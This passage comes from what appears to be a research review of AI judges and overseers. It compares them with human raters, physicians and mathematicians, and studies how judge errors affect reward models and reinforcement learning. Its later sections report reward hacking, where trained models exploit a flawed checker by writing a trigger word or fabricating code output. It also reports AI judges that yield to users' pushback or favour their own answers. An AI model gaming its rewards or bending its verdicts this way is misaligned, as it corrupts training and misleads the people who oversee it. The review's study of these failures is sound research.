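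Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and contradicting itself counted as a mistake. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 56.6 per cent of the time with the better of two prompts. A judge that guessed but kept the same answer both times would score about 50 per cent. The best model tested, o3-mini, reached 80.9 per cent, and newer models would probably do better.

JudgeBench also tests whether judging is easier than answering, which decides whether the factor-of-two limit applies. Judging was mostly no easier for the models of 2024. GPT-4o solved 54.6 per cent of the questions itself, almost the same as its score as a judge. In maths it scored 75 per cent as a judge and 59 per cent as a solver, but in coding it solved 74 per cent of the problems and picked the correct program only 60 per cent of the time.

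A high score on JudgeBench is good evidence that a judge can spot errors in exam-style answers. It is weaker evidence that the judge can review an agent's work. In that setting, the judge doesn't know in advance that exactly one of two options is wrong, and the mistake may be an action the policy forbids. A team would do better to build test cases from its own work, even if it could verify only a few hundred.

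AI judges also contradict each other about facts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges compare pairs of answers, both overall and on separate qualities such as clarity and correctness. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed 91.5 per cent of the time about which was more harmful, but only 64.2 per cent of the time about which was more factually accurate. When two judges contradict each other about a fact, a team can know that at least one is wrong, even without an answer key.

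### Consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a single model's answers. It uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup should give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

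The method is most useful where no person is good enough to mark the answers. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, so people can't say whether its evaluation of a position is correct. But when a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so the engine's evaluation shouldn't change either. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 200,000 positions. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in a fifth of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180.

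These failures were rare, but a search designed to look for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold. The researchers also found contradictions in language models that anyone could recognise. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

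*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) later extended the checks on forecasts with a longer list of rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event implies another, the implied event can't be less likely. For any two events, their separate probabilities must add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do.

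Consistency checks can prove that a model has made a mistake, but passing them doesn't show that its answers are right. A forecaster with no knowledge of the subject would pass all four of these checks by answering "50 per cent" to every question, and an overseer that approved everything would be just as consistent. The checks also miss any error that the model repeats in the same way across related questions. For instance, an overseer that always trusts confident writing could pass every check that doesn't change the writing style.

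Finding a contradiction also doesn't show how to fix it. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and its opposite 30 per cent. Raising both by 5 points makes them consistent, but if 60 was correct, that forecast is now worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems that now rival expert human forecasters still contradict themselves, and that simple ways of making their forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. In the paper, training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them improved both consistency and accuracy.

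A team that can verify only a few answers could use some of them to check cases where the overseer's judgments contradict each other, since at least one of those judgments must be wrong. It would still need to verify a random sample to find the mistakes that the overseer makes consistently.

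## Which people AI judges already outperform

AI judges already do better on some tasks than the people who would otherwise do them. How meaningful that comparison is depends on who those people were, how much time they had and who wrote the answer key.

### Checking facts against crowd workers

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thoroughly described comparisons. It used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority vote became the gold label.

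The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from worked examples by another group of skilled raters. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the third or so of runs that broke the required format, and took the most common verdict from the rest.

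The study compared the AI judge with 475 people from Prolific. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They paid the raters by the hour, gave them a short tutorial and a quiz, and told them to put quality before speed. Like the AI judge, the raters could search the web. They checked about 25 sentences an hour.

The AI matched the gold labels 87.7 per cent of the time and a single rater 75.1 per cent. With five or six ratings per sentence, the raters' majority vote scored 80.6. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7 for the same vote, which would cut the AI's lead to three points.)

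So the AI clearly beat the typical rater in this pool. We can't tell from this study whether it would beat a trained fact-checker, because trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key and were not scored individually. The model had also learned from skilled people's work, while the Prolific raters had only the tutorial.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues then looked for sentences on which people still did better. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of its usable runs that gave its most common verdict, which is at least 50 per cent for a yes-or-no question. Confidence was 62 per cent or lower on 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3 per cent.

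The researchers kept the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and used the people's vote on the other 280 sentences. If a share $s$ of the items goes to people, who are right at rate $h$ where the AI is right at rate $a$, overall accuracy changes by

$$s(h-a) = \frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

That raised the total from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. The raters were worse than the AI overall, but they only had to be better on the 15 per cent of sentences they received.

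This kind of routing works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. If its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, the 280 sentences would have been typical of the whole set, and handing them to people would have lowered the score. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. Routing at a range of other cut-offs also scored higher than the AI alone.

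They next tried to make people better at rating those 280 sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. They tested nine kinds of help, with about 70 raters in each group. Without help, a single rater was right 67.3 per cent of the time. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out.

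Showing raters only the search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, worked best and raised their accuracy to 73.3 per cent. Their accuracy rose by eight points where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. When they saw two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, they reached 64.9 per cent, no better than with no help. In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters with the evidence was 84.5 per cent accurate on the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent.

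People who had taken part in earlier rounds could join that follow-up, so practice may explain some of the gain, and a third round of experiments suggests that it does. By then, unaided raters from the same pool individually scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1. Using their votes on the uncertain sentences gave 90.3 per cent overall, and adding the evidence made almost no difference (90.5). This time, showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered single raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

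Over the study, the AI's lead over a typical rater fell from 12.6 points to 5, although the AI had not changed. Extra pay improved raters' accuracy much less than practice did. The researchers offered one group a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80 per cent accuracy, but unaided raters improved only from 67.3 to 68.9 per cent on the uncertain sentences, which could easily be chance. A team that tests its AI judge against newly hired raters will get a result that favours the AI and may not hold against raters with a month's experience.

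### The argument over "superhuman"

SAFE, a fact-checker that Google DeepMind published in 2024, started a dispute about which people AI judges should be compared with. It broke answers into separate facts and checked each with Google searches. It agreed with crowd workers on 72 per cent of about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

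If that sample was typical, SAFE was right and the workers wrong on about 21 per cent of all the facts, and the reverse was true on at most 7 per cent. That would put SAFE at least 14 points ahead in accuracy. Any shared mistakes on the facts they agreed on would lower both scores equally. The researchers wrote that language models could achieve "superhuman" rating performance.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared this to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman, and argued that SAFE should be compared with professional fact-checkers. Marcus seems right about the word, but his objection is a much weaker argument against using SAFE in place of crowd workers, since SAFE did outperform them.

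Tests against professionals gave weaker results. In 2023 PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, tested ChatGPT on 40 claims that its own reporters had rated, and ChatGPT gave the same rating half the time. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test, in which 15 models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. Both tests treated PolitiFact's ratings as correct, so no model could have beaten the professionals. The larger test also required models to pick one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than deciding whether a sentence is accurate.

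The same problem had affected tests of language understanding for years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores on popular benchmarks and noted that IBM had tested its chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov, one of the best players ever, whereas language researchers often estimated a "human baseline" vaguely. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests, the best systems beat the human score on six.

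Some of those human scores came from people who were hurried, badly paid or not experts. For one reading test, the crowd workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. For SQuAD, another benchmark, workers were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. One worker's answers were then scored as the human performance, with the other workers' answers treated as correct. For a test of word meanings, the annotators were not lexicographers and had no list of the possible senses.

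People also answered only 100 questions on each of six SuperGLUE tests, while the models answered them all. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0 per cent and the best of the leading models scored 92.4. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is about 3 points, so the model's lead could have been due to chance.

Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. A model can gain marks from these errors by learning quirks in the training data that predict the wrong label, while a careful person who has not seen those data will lose marks for answering correctly. These benchmarks are now obsolete, but a 2026 comparison can have any of the same faults.

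### Graders compared with physicians

Later studies tested AI graders against professionals. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a grader to decide whether a medical answer meets each of a set of written criteria. To check the grader, 186 physicians made 60,896 of these decisions on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

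The grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is more informative than the raw agreement rate here because physicians chose "met" 77 per cent of the time. A grader that always chose "met" would therefore agree with them 77 per cent of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.707 from an independent rerun on 3,000 of the answers.

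GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians between 55 and 75 per cent of the time, and physicians agreed with each other within the same range. It therefore predicted what another physician would say about as well as a typical physician did. On 52 HealthBench cases that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) covers, other graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, slightly below the 0.728 that physicians scored against each other.

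The choice of answer key can change these scores substantially. In another part of *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels. An AI grader that scored 0.80 would look better than the physicians if a team compared it with the first score, and clearly worse if the team compared it with the other two.

The strongest medical result so far comes from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its criteria are narrow, and each one that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a source document. Three physicians who had not helped write the criteria made 1,296 decisions about one model's answers. The automated grader had a macro F1 of 0.930 against their majority vote, and the individual physicians averaged 0.904.

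The researchers scored the physicians and the grader against different answer keys, but both keys were in effect majority votes of three people. They compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. The comparison is reasonably fair if the fourth physician was about as reliable as the others.

The grader's lead is small, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. The physicians did better at spotting critical errors, probably the most important part of the job (0.930 against 0.906), but that difference could also be chance. The grader's largest lead was on criteria about clinical recommendations (0.873 against 0.809). It had smaller leads on the two kinds of criteria about using evidence, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating those as a real advantage because the right verdicts there were ambiguous.

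### Whole pieces of professional work

Judging a complete piece of work is harder than checking one criterion. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, compared models' work with professionals' work on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The professionals had at least four years' experience and an average of 14, and had passed an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Experts from the relevant occupation compared the results without being told who had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

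OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time. Picking a winner at random would give 50 per cent under the scoring rule, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of a second expert's. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not mark reliably, for example because they needed internet access.

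The grader was less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This weakness is especially serious for a company that wants to grade its own newest model, and OpenAI still recommended human experts as the main method.

### Marking proofs

Mathematical proofs leave less room for taste, and AI judges have had more trouble with them. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for university-level problems. The 48 human markers all had PhD-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science and worked only within their own research fields. They spent more than 1,000 hours marking. Two marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

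The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of the seven AI judges, passed 74.1 per cent, including 38 per cent of the proofs that the experts had failed. Those figures imply that it also failed about 9 per cent of the proofs that the experts had passed. Of 1,000 proofs, it would accept about 123 bad ones and reject about 59 good ones. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed three-quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed.

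The judges' leniency varied by subject. Several gave much higher marks than the experts in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. Some were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, apparently because they penalised proofs for skipping routine steps that a specialist would accept.

Gonzalez and colleagues used the experts' verdicts as the answer key and did not measure how many flawed proofs a single expert would have accepted, though one working alone would presumably have accepted some too. The AI judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and models have become far better at mathematics since then.

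As with permission prompts, a high agreement rate on proofs can be nearly worthless. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), only about 30 per cent of the sampled proofs deserved a pass, so a judge that failed every proof would agree with the human graders 71.5 per cent of the time.

### Reviewing scientific papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers with the official peer reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether it came with enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

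| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

On the combined measure of being correct, highly significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 beat even the top-rated human, although it was wrong almost twice as often. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the top-rated human on this measure and were correct less often than GPT-5.2. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6 per cent of cases.

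The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit. This may have helped the AI, though the researchers call it a stricter bar. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos, which count against a human who lists everything. The top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, and GPT-5.2 made 259. (Both counts include some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them.) An author with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's review, but an overseer needs to find as many of the serious faults as possible, and the best human was still well ahead at that.

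The scientists' judgements were not very consistent either. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8 per cent of the time. But most criticisms were rated correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82 per cent of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46 per cent of the human reviewers' points, so replacing the people would have lost more than half of those points.

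Many researchers seem to like AI reviews. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had an AI system review submissions and then surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews over human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, and it measured what people thought of the reviews, not how many errors the reviews caught.

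### How results vary by task and by person

The widest survey of tasks is a little old. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human ratings, a collection they call Judge-Bench (unrelated to the similarly named JudgeBench). Where the data allowed, they also estimated how well one human rater matched the combined ratings of the group. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, given as kappa for categories and rank correlation for scores:

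| Task | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Checking summaries against their sources | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Scoring English-to-German translations | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Scoring replies in casual conversation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Judging whether chatbot conversations are safe | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o beat a single rater in only one of the 14 comparisons that included an estimate of a single rater's performance, the one on recipes. These comparisons slightly favored the rater, because each rater's own answers were part of the group's combined rating. On safety and toxicity, models often declined to answer, and the researchers filled the gaps with random ratings, which also lowered the models' scores. Newer models would do better on many of these tasks, but a single average would still hide the difference between performance on recipes and on conversations.

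In the datasets with scores, every model's judgments were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern when dietitians and psychologists tested it, and machine translation researchers had found a similar gap between crowd workers and professionals. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features of the text.

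In the more recent studies, AI judges most clearly outperform people with little training or little attention to spare, such as new Prolific raters and Claude Code users clicking through permission prompts. They roughly match individual professionals when someone has already broken the task into small written criteria, as in the medical benchmarks, but do worse when they have to weigh a whole piece of work or find the one broken step in a long proof. No study has yet shown an AI judge beating the best available experts at finding faults. The peer review results come closest, with a larger share of the AI's criticisms being useful, but the human still made more useful criticisms in total.

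AI judges may be particularly weak at noticing missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems combined caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms. The papers were also not given to human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have noticed the gaps. Giving the same papers to a few experienced psychologists would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

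## Whether random errors average out in training

Most of the comparisons so far score an AI judge one verdict at a time, but a model in training learns from thousands of verdicts. It may learn the pattern most of them share and not the random errors. If so, an overseer that is right only as often as a typical rater could train a model almost as well as an expert would, and the best human standard would be hard to justify for overseers used in training.

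### What random flips do to the training signal

Suppose a judge rates each answer yes or no, and each rating flips at random with probability $\eta$. A good answer gets a yes with probability $1-\eta$ and a bad one with probability $\eta$, so the expected gap between them is

$$(1-\eta) - \eta = 1 - 2\eta$$

compared with 1 for a judge that never errs. At $\eta = 0.25$, half the gap remains. Good answers still score higher on average, so a learner with enough data will put the two in the right order. It needs more data because the noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of ratings, which means that half the gap takes roughly four times as many.

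| Ratings flipped | Gap that remains | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.84 | 1.4 times as many |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 times |

One rating from the best rater in the introduction, who is right 92 per cent of the time, is therefore worth about 2.8 ratings from a rater who is right 75 per cent of the time. If the best rater charges ten times as much per rating, the less accurate rater is better value.

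Judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a more general measure, $J$, which is 1 minus the share of good answers the judge rejects, minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A strict judge that rejects 40 per cent of good answers and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.5, the same as a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the good answers and a quarter of the bad ones.

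Errors do not average out if they are concentrated on one kind of item. Suppose the judge is still wrong on 25 per cent of items, but these are now all the items of one kind, such as answers that admit uncertainty. The judge is still right 75 per cent of the time overall, but on that kind of item it always prefers the worse answer, so the gap is −1. More data will make the learner more certain of the wrong order. This can happen even if the judge gets some items of that kind right. If the errors all fall within a third of the items, the judge is wrong 75 per cent of the time there and the gap is −0.5. If they fall within half of the items, the gap there is zero and the learner gets no signal.

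Whether a judge's errors count as random depends on what the learner can recognise. The judge may misjudge a particular answer every time, but if that answer has nothing in common with the others it misjudges, the learner can't pick up a wrong rule from them, and the errors will mostly behave like noise.

### Learners that outperform their teachers

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test results of 861 patients and decided whether each was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each clinician's judgments, without using the true diagnoses. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. Each formula applied the same weights to every patient, so it kept the clinician's general approach but averaged out their day-to-day inconsistency.

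The improvement was small, though. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses. Formulas fitted to those judgments reached 0.31, and a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. Removing the inconsistency closed only about a sixth of the gap between 0.28 and 0.46. Much of the rest presumably came from weights that the clinicians consistently got wrong.

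Neural networks can tolerate far more noise than this if it is truly random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled copies for every correctly labelled image. The networks still read more than 90 per cent of new digits correctly. With ten possible digits, 100 random labels give each digit about ten labels, and the correctly labelled image raises the right digit's count to about 11. With enough images, that small lead was sufficient for the networks to learn the right digit.

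In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on the chess games of weak players. A model trained only on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when it nearly always chose the move it gave the highest probability. Choosing this way is a kind of majority vote, which filters out individual players' blunders but would keep a blunder that most of them make. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games.

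Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to oversight in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, then measured how much of the gap between that weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels it closed. On standard language tasks, it closed nearly 80 per cent of the gap when the training method encouraged it to favour its own confident answers. Ordinary training closed only about 10 per cent of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like an AI judge's. With longer training, the strong models began to copy the weak one's mistakes, and their accuracy fell.

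These are old models, but researchers have since removed the outside teacher altogether. A model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match its own majority answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes one case in which only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it, so the method correctly gave them no reward. One model's score on a maths competition rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent.

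That kind of averaging can stop working as training proceeds. In another run Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent over 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. This probably happened because the model's answers became more alike, so its wrong answers more often matched a wrong majority answer.

### Reward models trained on wrong preferences

People make more errors when comparing answers of similar quality, because these are harder to rank. The Bradley–Terry model, the reward-model formula in the introduction, assumes this pattern of errors. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that if this assumption and some technical conditions hold, a reward model given enough comparisons will recover the true differences in quality.

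Sun and colleagues also tested how well this works with limited data. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and simulated annotators who made errors on 5 to 38 per cent of 40,000 comparisons, mostly when the two answers were close in quality. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test question. The picks got worse as errors increased, by an amount that depended on the training method. The Bradley–Terry formula did best when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. Above that, the picks worsened less with a simpler method that predicts from each answer alone whether it will win its comparison. They also got better reward models by having the annotators compare answers to different questions, which tend to differ more in quality and so are easier to rank.

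A team with typical annotators can therefore recover some of the loss without hiring better ones. But the simulated annotators had no shared biases, so the experiment can't show how well either method works when annotators do share them.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly real annotators hold their preferences. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

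This suggests that many of these preferences were weak, and weak preferences are likely to vary from day to day. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. The result doesn't mean that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary project records the original choice and swaps nothing, and the participants could not see the two answers side by side when they explained their choices.

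Wu also tried a similar trick on 15 AI judges, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but argued for the other answer, the typical judge gave in 91 per cent of the time. Such errors are not random, because they all lean towards what the user has just said.

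In the last part of the study, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger model required 33 per cent. Under the $1-2\eta$ formula, the gap would halve at 25 per cent.

Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranked the preferred answer higher, hardly changed. It fell by less than one percentage point when 10 per cent of the labels were reversed, and for the small model it stayed above 61 per cent with 30 per cent reversed. Wu treats this mainly as a warning that a team monitoring only accuracy would miss the damage. The small change is also mathematically expected, because randomly reversing labels shrinks the gap between the preferred and rejected answers but keeps their order.

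The shrinking still had a cost. When the reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers, their choices got worse as the share of reversed labels rose, until at 50 per cent they were no better than picking at random. The reward models' own scores for the chosen answers kept climbing regardless. (The measure of quality was the reward model trained on the unaltered labels, which had errors of its own.)

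Wu then reversed 30 per cent of the labels in three ways and compared each resulting model with one trained on the original labels. Reversing labels at random changed the preferred answer on 20 per cent of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the clearest difference changed it on 23 per cent, and reversing those with the smallest difference changed it on 40 per cent, nearly as many as when all the labels were random. Real annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs but don't mislabel all of them, so the last test is harsher than real annotation.

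### Finding the wrong labels

Scattered mistakes are also easier to find and correct. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) give every comparison its own correction term, which can offset a label that contradicts the rest, and add a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. They prove the method can learn the reward about as accurately as from clean data, even if someone chose the wrong labels on purpose.

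The proof requires wrong labels to be rare. The bound on the method's error includes a term proportional to the share of wrong labels. If that share stays at 25 per cent, collecting more data doesn't shrink the term. The result is therefore reassuring if a few annotators are careless or malicious, but much less so if the overseer is wrong a quarter of the time.

A reward model can also help identify the labels most worth checking. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label comparisons in two datasets, then trained a reward model on those labels. People checked some of the comparisons where the reward model disagreed with the label it had been trained on. After several rounds, people had labelled 6 to 7 per cent of the data, and the labels were about as accurate as if people had done all of them. The method relies on most of the original labels being right.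 If the language model made the same mistake throughout, the reward model would learn it too and agree with the wrong labels, so they would not be picked out for checking.

### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

Much recent work skips the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's final answer or runs its code, and the result serves as the reward. An AI judge can take the program's place. The model usually writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. With $r_i$ as the reward for one answer, the advantage that drives learning is

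$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs and reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen share $p$ of groups. This reverses every advantage in those groups, so the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the true one. The final model's test scores were within about one percentage point of those from normal training with up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, within about two points at 30 per cent, and substantially lower from 40 per cent. The experiment used only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true loss at 20 per cent could be nearly three points.

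Reversing individual answers did more damage than reversing whole groups. The best score was 0.900 with no errors. At an error rate of 10 per cent, it was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with individual answers reversed. One possible reason is that individual errors can make a bad answer score higher than a good one in the same group.

Other experiments broadly support the idea that models can learn from very noisy rewards. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's score on a maths test rose from 5 to 72 per cent when the rewards on 40 per cent of questions were reversed, and to 76 per cent when the rewards were clean. Training with a checker whose $J$ is zero should not improve the model, and training with one whose $J$ is negative should make it worse. *Rate or Fate?* confirmed both predictions on programming tasks, according to the review.

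Plesner and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced the artificial errors with real AI judges, which had to predict whether each program would pass its tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. They ran each judge only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but random flips can't easily explain why rewards rose while quality fell.

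### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, so they always knew the right answer and could choose exactly which mistakes the checker made. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20 to 90 per cent correct.

Random errors and wrong rejections of good answers mostly slowed the models' learning. This was true even in an extreme test where the checker rejected everything written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other kept writing English but repeated words in a way that confused the language detector, and both then learned arithmetic.

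Wrongly accepting bad answers was much more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models soon got nearly everything accepted and stopped improving. A checker that accepted anything containing the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. One model began its mostly sound working with that word, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 per cent, compared with 86 per cent under an accurate checker. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. The model had learned to write computer code it couldn't run and to make up the output.

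The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. "Certainly" fits easily into a correct solution, whereas "python" led the model away from working out the sum. A checker's overall error rate is little help in predicting such harm. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of wrong answers the checker accepted to those on one side of the correct answer. The checker made fewer errors at first, but the model trained with it ended up worse.

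When one training step in ten used an accurate checker, progress that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required accurate checks on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger, though they also included correct working.

The researchers planted these errors deliberately, and a real judge's weaknesses may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary programming tests that let some bad programs pass. The gaps in the tests were permanent, but the model did not learn to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests raised rewards during training by about 8 points and changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

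### Where the results conflict

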